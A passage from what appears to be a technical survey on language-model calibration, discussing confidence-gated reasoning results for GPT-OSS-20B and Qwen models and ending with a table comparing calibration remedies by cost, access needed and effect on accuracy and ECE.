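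Token use fell less than the use of reasoning did. No signal worked well for every model. The probability of "true" worked best for both Qwen models but avoided less than 5% of the reasoning for GPT-OSS-20B. Stated confidence was nearly useless because all three models still reasoned on about 99% or more of the questions.

A perfect signal would do much better. If GPT-OSS-20B had reasoned only when its direct answer was wrong, it would have reached 85.0% accuracy while reasoning on 46% of the questions. That is 5.1 points higher than if it always reasoned, because reasoning changed some of its correct direct answers to wrong ones.

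Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured the combined system's accuracy and computation but did not test whether it was better calibrated. It might not be, because a token probability of 0.9 can correspond to a different accuracy for a direct answer than for one that follows a chain of thought. To put both kinds of answer on one reliable scale, a user would probably have to recalibrate them separately.

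### Costs and effects compared

| Remedy | Cost | Access needed | Effect on accuracy | Effect on calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Labelled answers, very little computing | Label probabilities | None | Mostly small gains, with ECE sometimes worse |
| Scaling-binning | Enough labelled answers to fill the bins | Label probabilities | None if it changes only the confidence score | ECE near zero on two of four tasks, but errors no easier to spot |
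| Several prompts or sets of examples | 4 to 20 short runs per question | Label probabilities | Little change | ECE 13% to 59% lower on two datasets |
| Asking again from a finished chain | One short extra answer, plus labelled answers | Token probabilities and the chain | None | ECE not measured. Discrimination slightly better than agreement among eight chains on mathematics |
| Second pass over the reasoning | One more response that reads the whole chain | The chain | None | Better for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
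| Record of past confidence | 50 scored questions once, then a longer prompt | The model's text | Almost none beyond the effect of asking for steps | Lower ECE but slightly worse discrimination |
| Fine-tuning to answer directly | Labelled questions and a training run | The model's weights | Higher, but usually by less than with reinforcement learning | Much lower ECE |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards accurate confidence | A longer training run on questions with checkable answers | The model's weights | 0.9 to 1.6 points below training for right answers only | Much lower ECE and much better discrimination |
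| Reasoning only at low confidence | A direct answer to every question, and a chain for most | Token probabilities for the signals that worked | Up to 1 point lower at the chosen threshold | Not tested |
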